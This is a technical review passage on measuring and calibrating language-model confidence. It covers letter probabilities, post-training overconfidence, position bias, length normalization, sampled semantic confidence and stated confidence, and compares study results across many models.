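A model can pick the best of four options without judging whether any of them is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models can make that judgment by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing the model twenty solved examples didn't help.

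This matters for free text, where nothing guarantees that any of the model's candidate answers is correct. The good results on ordinary multiple-choice questions depend partly on that guarantee. But the trouble may have come from the phrase "none of the above" rather than from judging single answers. When Kadavath and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, either the right one or a random wrong one, and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident near 0% and 100%.

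### Post-training

Most people use models that have been through post-training, meaning instruction tuning (training on examples of good responses to instructions) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs). The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's probabilities for A, B, C and D against its accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was significantly worse. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI tested, so the model probably didn't become less calibrated because it lost knowledge.

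Reinforcement learning has a different optimum from text prediction. If the model in the earlier example gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1 - q)$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the model does best by always choosing B, even though B is right only 70% of the time. Training may stop before reaching that point, but it pushes probabilities toward the extremes.

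Nakkiran and colleagues found results that fit this explanation when they measured the calibration of three related models over the meanings of free-text answers. A base model and an instruction-tuned version were both trained with penalties that favor accurate probabilities. They were better calibrated than a third version, which was trained further to favor preferred answers over rejected ones and was significantly miscalibrated.

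Post-training may damage calibration in a fairly simple way. Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens a distribution by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. With four options at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the top one to about 0.68. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's choices and accuracy don't change.

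Newer models show the same loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, using letter probabilities. It also tests the post-trained versions without the chat format, the markers that separate user and assistant turns.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without chat | ECE, post-trained in chat |
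|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase came from post-training, and about 0.03 came from the chat format. Accuracy went up, so difficulty can't explain the worse calibration.

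Gemma 3 (4B) is an extreme case. Its error rate is 0.419 and its ECE is 0.421, and the two would be equal for a model that gave every chosen letter a probability of 1. (The study describes calculating ECE over all four options, but a model that was always certain would then score only about 0.21 at this accuracy, so the published figures seem to cover chosen answers only.) Letter probabilities from such a model are almost useless for deciding which answers to check. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost much less, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each model.

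### Bias toward particular letters

Models also tend to give some letters higher probabilities than others, whatever the question. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave models 1,000 MMLU questions on which each letter was correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. On the full test, its accuracy was 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

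The bias could come from the letter or the position, since A is also the first option. Zheng and colleagues tested the two separately in GPT-3.5-turbo. When they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the third option, the bias barely changed, and the standard deviation of accuracy across letters went from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. The letters were the main cause for this model, but several other models still had a strong position bias without them.

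Zheng and colleagues treat the observed probability of a letter as the product of the model's general preference for that letter and its confidence in the option beside it, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. To see the effect on calibration, suppose a model's preference is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, and its confidence is 0.5 in the right option, with the rest split equally among the three distractors. The right option's observed probability is then 0.67 if it is labeled A and 0.43 if it is labeled D. A model with the same preferences but no information about the question would give A a probability of 0.4 and be right a quarter of the time.

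Zheng and colleagues estimate the bias by reordering the options on a small share of the questions, then divide it out of the answer probabilities for the rest. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested this kind of correction on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. The correction roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the right answer, but almost as many answers as before changed when the options were reordered. Combining each order with its reverse reduced the accuracy differences by a similar amount and also removed about a third of the answer changes, partly by making the model settle on the same wrong option.

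Ok and colleagues also found that answers changed mostly on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. The bias therefore mostly affects answers in which the model already has low confidence. A high letter probability is less likely to result from the ordering, although a model can give the same wrong option in every order.

Larger models are less affected by the position of the right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer through all four positions on MMLU and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left GPT-5.2 at 3.6. Models with extended reasoning were barely affected. On Chinese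 questions, however, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points with step-by-step reasoning.

These differences in accuracy don't show that reasoning makes letter probabilities better calibrated. A model that reasons first has often named its answer before it writes the letter. The probability of the letter may then measure only how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

### One answer, many wordings

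When an answer can be worded in several ways, the probability of any one wording can be much lower than the probability of the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with 0.3, "The capital is Paris" with 0.1 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The most likely string has a probability of 0.5, but the three wordings that mean Paris add up to 0.9. If the model is right on 90% of such questions, its string probabilities make it look underconfident by 40 percentage points. Stated confidence usually errs in the other direction, toward overconfidence, as GPT-4o's does on SimpleQA.

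Splitting also affects the order of the scores. Suppose that on a question about a date, the same model gives one year a probability of 0.6 and another year 0.4, with no alternative wordings. Its string confidence is higher for the year (0.6) than for Paris (0.5), even though it is much less confident that the year is correct. A correction that raises all the scores can't fix this, because it would keep the year above Paris.

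Holtzman, West and colleagues described the problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and one of the options is "whirlpool bath". A model that scores each option as a continuation of the question gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't one of the options. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

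To isolate the effect, they reversed questions about causes. Normally the model scores different explanations for why a bar closed, such as "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM". These two explanations had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, a factor of about 55 if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed version, the model is given each explanation and scores the same sentence about the bar closing. That sentence had a log-probability of about −12 with either explanation.

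The effect is clear for the probabilities but less so for accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason choosing answers by raw probability works badly. Yet reversing the questions raised the accuracy of this method for four of the eight model sizes they tested, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%).

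*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that competition between wordings of the same answer can't change which option wins if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "Lyon" 0.1, the gap is 0.4 and the other wordings also total 0.4, so the example is exactly at the limit. But any probability that goes to another wording of the right answer lowers the model's measured confidence in that answer, even when the choice stays the same.

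Holtzman and colleagues correct for rare wordings by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt. This often improves the choice of answer, but the ratio isn't a confidence. An answer with a probability of 0.001 after the generic prompt and 0.02 after the question scores 20, which can't be compared with a share of correct answers.

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings still gives a probability. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tried this on multiple-choice questions in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, scoring the full text of each option. They generated paraphrases by translating each option into German and back, then summed the probabilities of up to five. In one example, the right answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. With two further paraphrases, the probabilities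 add up to 1.48, so each was presumably rescaled against the other options.

This lowered the ECE of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder one. The gains were small because the model's main problem was overconfidence, with many scores near 0 or 1. Wording mattered less because Jiang and colleagues rescaled the scores across the options, which cancels the probability lost to other wordings if every option loses the same share. Five automatic paraphrases also cover only some of the ways to write an answer, which sampled confidence doesn't need to list.

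### Long answers and length normalization

Longer answers involve more choices of wording, and each choice lowers the product of the token probabilities. In the Paris example, every answer that begins "The capital is" ends with "Paris", so "Paris" has a probability of 1 after those three words. The full answer still has a probability of only 0.1 because the model could have worded the opening differently, not because it is unsure of the capital.

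The usual remedy is the geometric mean that Kim and Kang use, known as length normalization. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is

$$s(a) = P(a \mid q)^{1/T}.$$

If each word in the example is one token, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Tokens | String probability | Length-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| It is Paris | 3 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| The capital is Paris | 4 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
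| Lyon | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The normalized scores add up to 1.83, so they can't be the probabilities of four competing answers. None of the scores for Paris is near 0.9, and the highest is for a string that the model writes less often than plain "Paris".

Normalization can also hide a model's doubt about its answer. Suppose the model writes "Lyon" with probability 0.1, followed by five tokens that are certain once "Lyon" is there. The string probability is 0.1, but the normalized score is $0.1^{1/6}$, or about 0.68, which is higher than the score for "Paris". The score is high because it averages the one uncertain token, which determines the answer, with five predictable ones. Raw string probability makes a model look underconfident, while a normalized score can make it look underconfident or overconfident, depending on how much the model writes.

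Most of the evidence for length normalization concerns choosing between options. Holtzman and colleagues found that it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to a text, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on easy science questions. They suggest that it works partly because longer strings are less likely in any context, so dividing by length roughly removes the part of the score unrelated to the question. A score can help rank options in this way without being calibrated.

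### An open set of alternatives

The two formats would still differ even if different wordings of the same answer were grouped perfectly. Letter probabilities are rescaled over four options, but free text has no fixed list of wrong answers. Suppose that, for the earlier question about the IEEE award, a model gives Michio Sugeno 0.02, each of three distractors 0.005, and other names the remaining 0.965. Its confidence in Sugeno is 0.02 in free text. With the four options, it would be 0.02 / 0.035, or about 0.57, if listing them did nothing except exclude the other names.

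Both numbers can be well calibrated. The first is the chance that Sugeno is right when any name is possible, and the second is the chance that he is right given that one of the four options is. A user who took 0.57 as the chance that the free-text answer is right would therefore be mistaken, even if the model were well calibrated in both formats.

Rescaling free-text probabilities requires someone to choose the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues did this for questions whose answers had to be copied from a passage. They searched the passage for candidate phrases, kept the five most promising, and rescaled over those, so a phrase's probability could rise because the search had missed other plausible answers. They attribute the smaller benefit of their corrections on these questions than on multiple-choice questions to the quality of the candidates. They left out fully free-form questions because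 correct paraphrases were too hard to grade.

### P(True) on the model's own answers

P(True) avoids the problems of wording, length and open alternatives because the judgment is always a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues tested it on trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage, mathematics word problems and programming tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples it was reasonably well calibrated, although the examples improved calibration more than they helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

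Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, more on tasks with short answers than on the mathematics solutions and programs. In nearly all cases, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

Post-training also worsens the calibration of P(True). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measures P(True) by asking about each MMLU option in turn. Averaged over the same six models, ECE rose from 0.10 for the base versions to 0.29 for the post-trained versions in chat. However, a model can have a low ECE without being able to tell right options from wrong ones. The base version of Gemma 3 (4B) had an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Since one option in four is correct, a model that always answered 25% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score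 of 0.1875, so Gemma's P(True) contained almost no information. The base version of Llama 3.1 (70B) had a similar ECE of 0.027 but a Brier score of 0.099, so it could tell many right options from wrong ones.

A chat format marks who wrote each turn, whereas Kadavath and colleagues' base models had no explicit marker separating their own text from someone else's. This adds a problem those models couldn't have had in the same form. When the same MMLU answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, average P(True) was 16 points higher and average ECE was 0.10 higher. In ordinary free-text use, the answer is always in the assistant's turn, where P(True) is most inflated. Moving it to the user's turn before asking for a judgment reduces the error without retraining.

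## Confidence from repeated answers with the same meaning

A free-text answer can have a low probability just because the model has many ways of wording it. Sampled confidence avoids this problem by counting how often repeated answers agree in meaning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, starting afresh each time, with sampling settings that let the answers vary.
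2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer.
4. Use that group's share of all the answers as the confidence.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Seven replies name Canberra in various wordings, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The model's answer is Canberra, with a confidence of 0.7. If the model is well calibrated, its most common answer is right on about 70% of the questions where seven of ten replies agree.

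Suppose 70% of sampled replies share one meaning, 20% share another, and the model's 70% confidence in the most common answer is perfectly calibrated. A new reply has the most common meaning 70% of the time, and that meaning is right 70% of the time, so the reply has that meaning and is right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. The smaller groups can add at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 points, if the second-largest group is right whenever the largest is wrong. A single reply is therefore right at most 55% of the time, and someone who reads one and gives it 70% confidence is overconfident.

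Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the model's probability of giving an answer. If its true probability of naming Canberra is 0.7, the share of samples that name Canberra has a standard error of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty.

The idea of grouping answers by meaning comes from work on semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Semantic entropy uses the shares $\pi_k$ of all the groups, not just the largest:

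$$H = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. With natural logarithms, a 7–2–1 split has an entropy of 0.80 and a 7–1–1–1 split has an entropy of 0.94, though the sampled confidence is 0.7 for both. Entropy can rank questions by how much their answers vary, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with a share of correct answers. Calibration tests use the largest share instead.

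The grouping step can also introduce errors. Separating "Seattle" from "Seattle, WA" makes confidence too low, and merging two different answers makes it too high. Nakkiran and colleagues compare final answers directly on mathematics problems, and on trivia they use a second language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Why training on tokens could calibrate meanings

A base model's training scores only the probability it assigns to the next token. This explains why the probability of an answer letter can be well calibrated. But the probability of a meaning is a sum over many strings, and training never scores that sum. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why it could become calibrated anyway.

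Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. A simple rule would reduce its training penalty. Whenever its confidence is 0.7, it could multiply the probability of every string in the top group by 0.64 and rescale. The group's total then becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The rule doesn't change how probability divides among the wordings within a group, so the only part of the average penalty that changes is

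$$-0.6 \log c - 0.4 \log(1 - c),$$

where $c$ is the total probability of the top group. This falls from 0.696 at $c = 0.7$ to 0.673 at $c = 0.6$.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence over meanings is perfectly calibrated if and only if adjusting the top answer's probability up or down, based on the model's confidence in it, can't reduce the average penalty.

The rest of the argument is less certain, because Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only weaker versions of its two steps. The first step assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The second is that this particular improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer. For example, to make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, the model has to adjust the probability of its first word according to how often that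 word leads to such an answer.

The explanation applies under three conditions:

- The model was trained with the next-token penalty, as in base training or instruction tuning on example responses.
- The model can predict the meaning of its own answer from the question alone. It doesn't have to predict the right answer.
- The questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception because it targets common misconceptions.

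The same reasoning could explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident. Developers usually stop training a language model before its penalty on new text starts to rise, but they often keep training a classifier as long as its error rate is acceptable, even if the penalty is rising.

### Base models, post-training and step-by-step reasoning

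Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt included five solved examples, and each model answered every question 50 times. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning.

Of the four datasets, GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math problems, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions.

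| Model and style of answer | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | Nearly always well calibrated | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, step by step | Underconfident | No test |
| Post-trained, direct answer | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained, step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 | No test |

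Base models that answered directly were well calibrated whether they wrote a single word or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. By contrast, the letter probabilities that Kadavath and colleagues measured became better calibrated as models grew.

Step-by-step reasoning violates the second condition, because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. The resulting underconfidence in base models comes partly from choosing the most common answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every problem, and its wrong answers are all different. The most common answer is then almost always right, but its confidence is only 0.6. That confidence would be accurate for a single attempt, which is right 60% of the time.

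Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the second condition directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which final answers the model would give. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted these answers well. The add-ons predicted poorly when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results support the explanation, but they cover only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

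These results show that writing an answer instead of choosing one isn't enough to cause miscalibration. Base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA when their confidence was measured from repeated answers, although GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.45 on the same dataset without answer options in Chhikara's experiment. The two studies used different models and different ways of measuring confidence, so they don't show which difference mattered more.

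The finding is of limited use to most people, because they use post-trained models. A model can also be well calibrated without knowing the answers. A model that gets few SimpleQA questions right can be well calibrated only if its average confidence is low too.

### Choosing and scoring an answer on the same samples

The four-step procedure uses the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share. An answer is more likely to be chosen when it happens to be overrepresented in the samples, so its measured share tends to be too high.

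Suppose a model gives each of two answers half of the time. Ten samples usually split unevenly, so the larger group's share averages 0.62 instead of the true 0.5. With 50 samples, the average is still 0.56. This upward bias almost disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others, because chance then rarely affects which answer is most common in the sample.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measure this effect and propose a correction in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They call the calibration error of sampled confidence Sem-ECE. In the held-out version, one set of samples is used to choose the answer and a separate set to measure how often that answer appears. The wrong group can still be chosen by chance, but chance no longer inflates the chosen group's score.

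The held-out version is biased in the other direction. Suppose a model's two possible answers have true shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the more common answer in five samples is chosen. The chosen answer's share of those five samples averages 0.70. The less likely answer is chosen 32% of the time, so the chosen answer's share of fresh samples averages 0.6 − 0.32 × 0.2, or about 0.54. This is below the more likely answer's true share of 0.6, but it is the correct average for the answers that were chosen. Both versions approach 0.6 as the number of samples grows.

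Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared the two versions with stated confidence on five commercial models, drawing 50 answers to each question. For the held-out version, they split the 50 answers in half at random ten times and averaged the results. These are the SimpleQA results:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, same samples | ECE, held-out samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
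| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

They also tested the models on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The held-out version had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Stated confidence was best in the other three (Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA).

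Holding samples out lowered the ECE in all 15 cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. Any method that lowers an overconfident model's confidence would produce some of that gain. Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that when the top two answers are moderately close, the held-out version can have a lower ECE even though it is further from the value that unlimited samples would give. Its advantage is clearest when the top two answers are almost tied.

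The choice between sampled and stated confidence matters more. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, it changes the ECE from 0.515 to about 0.18 or 0.20. Some of the difference may come from the study counting replies with no readable confidence as 100% confident.

Even the lowest held-out ECE on any dataset was 0.17, and on Humanity's Last Exam ECE ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Confidence from repeated answers is therefore not well calibrated for these commercial models, though it was for base models on SimpleQA by a similar measure. Post-training is a likely reason for the difference, but the study had no base versions of the five models to compare.

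### Long answers to scientific questions

Sampled confidence did much better in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which covers up to 20 open-weight models and seven datasets, mostly in science and mathematics. One experiment measured letter probabilities for base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The other compared four ways of measuring confidence on 685,000 long answers from 12 post-trained models.

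In the experiment on letters, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models spread their probability more and were about as well calibrated as base models or better. Müller and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options while reasoning, but they could not test whether this or some other part of training caused the difference.

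For the long answers, the models responded ten times to each prompt. On arithmetic problems they worked out a number, so this part of the experiment was truly free text. On multiple-choice questions they considered one option at a time and reasoned about whether it was correct. The four readings gave very different results:

- **Stated confidence** was usually one of a few high numbers and had no clear relationship with accuracy in instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions.
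- **P(True)** was near 1 for many models, whether or not the answer was right.
- **Claim-conditioned probability**, which multiplies together a confidence for each token after allowing for alternatives with the same meaning, was close to 0 for all long answers. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic dataset to 2,403 on a graduate-level science test, and a product of that many numbers below 1 becomes tiny.
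- **Sampled confidence** rose with accuracy and was well calibrated across model families and types of task.

P(True) probably fails for the same reason as letter probabilities, because it is itself the probability of a letter. Müller and colleagues argue that rescaling can't repair scores that are nearly all the same.

In the multiple-choice experiment, three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time and give the same answer every time. Judging each option separately is also a different task from picking an answer from a list, and the experiment doesn't compare the same questions with and without options.

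The study's main summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also weaker than calibration. A model whose accuracy was always half its confidence would be overconfident but still have a correlation of 1. The calibration plots are better evidence, and they also favor sampled confidence.

Müller and colleagues found good calibration in post-trained models that reasoned step by step, which one would not expect from either of the other two studies. The type of question may explain part of the difference. Mistakes in a long calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, so wrong answers tend to disagree, whereas a model that has learned a wrong fact is more likely to repeat it. The factual questions in SimpleQA were also chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models. In addition, Müller and colleagues scored every answer by how many other answers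 agreed with it, while Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most common one.

### Errors that a model repeats

A model that repeats the same wrong answer gets a high sampled confidence in that answer. Drawing more samples or holding some out won't correct this, because the confidence already accurately measures how often the model gives that answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 had this problem on SimpleQA. Wang, Xiao and colleagues report an average sampled confidence of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. Even if Claude had a confidence of 1 on every question it got right, its average on the others would have to be

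$$\frac{0.835 - 0.482}{1 - 0.482} \approx 0.68.$$

When Claude's most common answer was wrong, Claude gave that answer in at least 68% of its samples on average. A rule that accepts any majority answer would therefore accept many of these errors.

Claude's stated confidence was lower. With an accuracy of 0.482 and an ECE of 0.203, its average stated confidence could be at most about 0.69. A large gap between sampled and stated confidence might therefore be a useful warning sign for this model. It would be less useful for the other four, whose stated confidence was further from their accuracy on SimpleQA.

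A list of options prevents a model from repeating a wrong answer only if the list leaves that answer out. If the list includes it as a distractor, the model may choose it every time, and confidence estimated from repeated samples will be as misleading as in free text.

### Questions with several correct answers

Disagreement between replies can also be misleading when a question has several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking a model 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug. Six replies name acetaminophen, twelve name ibuprofen and two are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but its sampled confidence is only 0.6 for ibuprofen and 0.3 for acetaminophen. If the question had asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, which has one correct answer, 18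 correct replies would have given acetaminophen a confidence of 0.9.

To study this effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. Within each topic, they follow the same templates and differ in details such as the range of years, which keeps them similar apart from the number of correct answers. For example, a question might ask for one person who won a certain award between two dates, and a wider range allows more correct answers.

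They tested 15 ways of reading confidence on nine models. The results for Llama 3.1 (70B) show how three of them change:

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Sampled confidence | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% | 76.8% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% | 75.4% |

When questions had one correct answer, average sampled confidence was only 3 points above accuracy, but when they had six, it was 26 points below. Stated confidence and P(True) barely changed and were too high throughout. Their overconfidence shrank mainly because accuracy rose.

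When a question has several correct answers, sampled confidence can drop more for a model that knows more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's sampled confidence was 15 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one, while the 8-billion-parameter version's was only 6 points lower. The larger model gave a wider range of plausible answers, so its samples agreed less often.

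The problem also makes it harder to compare confidence scores across questions, because a low score can mean that the model is guessing or that it knows several good answers. The AUROC of Llama's sampled confidence fell from 0.802 on questions with one correct answer to 0.753 when Wang, Ni and colleagues mixed all four types of question. Ordinary multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because only one listed option is correct, even if the question would have several correct answers without the options.

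The proposed solution adds up the probabilities of the sampled answer strings instead of using only the largest group. This total is lower when the model spreads its probability over many answers that the samples miss. Counting replies wouldn't work, because the shares of all the groups always add up to 1. This method raised the AUROC on the mixed questions slightly, to 0.767, and did about as well as sampled confidence on questions with one correct answer.

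The method requires token probabilities, and it no longer measures confidence in a particular answer. A model that gives two wrong dates a probability of 0.5 each would get the same score as one that gives two correct drugs 0.5 each. Wang, Ni and colleagues evaluate the method by AUROC and find that it ranks answers somewhat better, but AUROC does not test whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to 80% accuracy.

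## Confidence that the model states in words

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence before, with or after its answer, and the timing changes what the number means. Chhikara's prompt asks for the number together with the answer, while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* asks for it in a separate step afterwards. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model rates its earlier answer by picking one of ten phrases instead of writing a number, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

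*CALIBER* (2026) explains why asking a model for its confidence before it answers differs from asking afterwards. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ its answer, and $c = 1$ if that answer is correct. Confidence stated beforehand estimates $P(c = 1 \mid x)$, and confidence stated afterwards estimates $P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts and states 60% confidence before each one. If it could check its work, it would state 100% after each success and 0% after each failure. Both sets of estimates are perfectly calibrated, but only the later ones show which attempts to discard.

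Measured calibration also depends on the scale the model uses to state its confidence. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested Gemma 2 (9B) on TriviaQA and found an ECE of 0.17 when it chose between "low", "medium" and "high", but 0.27 when it gave a percentage. They count "high" as 0.9, while 100% counts as 1, so a model that always picked the top of the scale would show the same difference of 0.1 without being any more or less sure.

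### A number written like any other text

If a model gives the answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, ordinary sampling does not make "70%" the most likely number for it to state as its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested whether the two are linked inside the model. At the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, its internal state predicted only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at a position just after the answer. Changing the earlier state did not change the stated number as it should if that number came directly from the answer probabilities.

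The probability a model assigns to its answer can rise without a rise in its stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked 200 answers by Qwen2.5-7B as a conversation continued, and in 172 cases the answer's probability rose while the stated confidence did not. Stated confidence changed differently across models in these conversations, so the size of this gap can't be generalized from Qwen2.5-7B.

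Context that has no bearing on correctness can also change the number. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layperson, with about the same accuracy. Repeating the request can change the number too. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), Claude's repeated ratings for the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.02 on one multiple-choice test and 0.13 on a harder one. Phrases of certainty are also unstable. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often answers with a given phrase were right and found that the ranking of phrases changed from one dataset to another.

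### More confidence in the model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests how a chat setting affects stated confidence, using the same six open-weight models and three conditions as its letter-probability experiment. The researchers fill in each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn as the answer. The model rates its confidence in each one as a percentage or with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert to numbers from 0 to 1. One option in four is right, so confidence should average 25% across the four options.

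| Average over six models, MMLU | ECE, percentage | ECE, phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, without chat | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, in chat, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained, in chat, answer in the user's turn | 0.43 | 0.24 |

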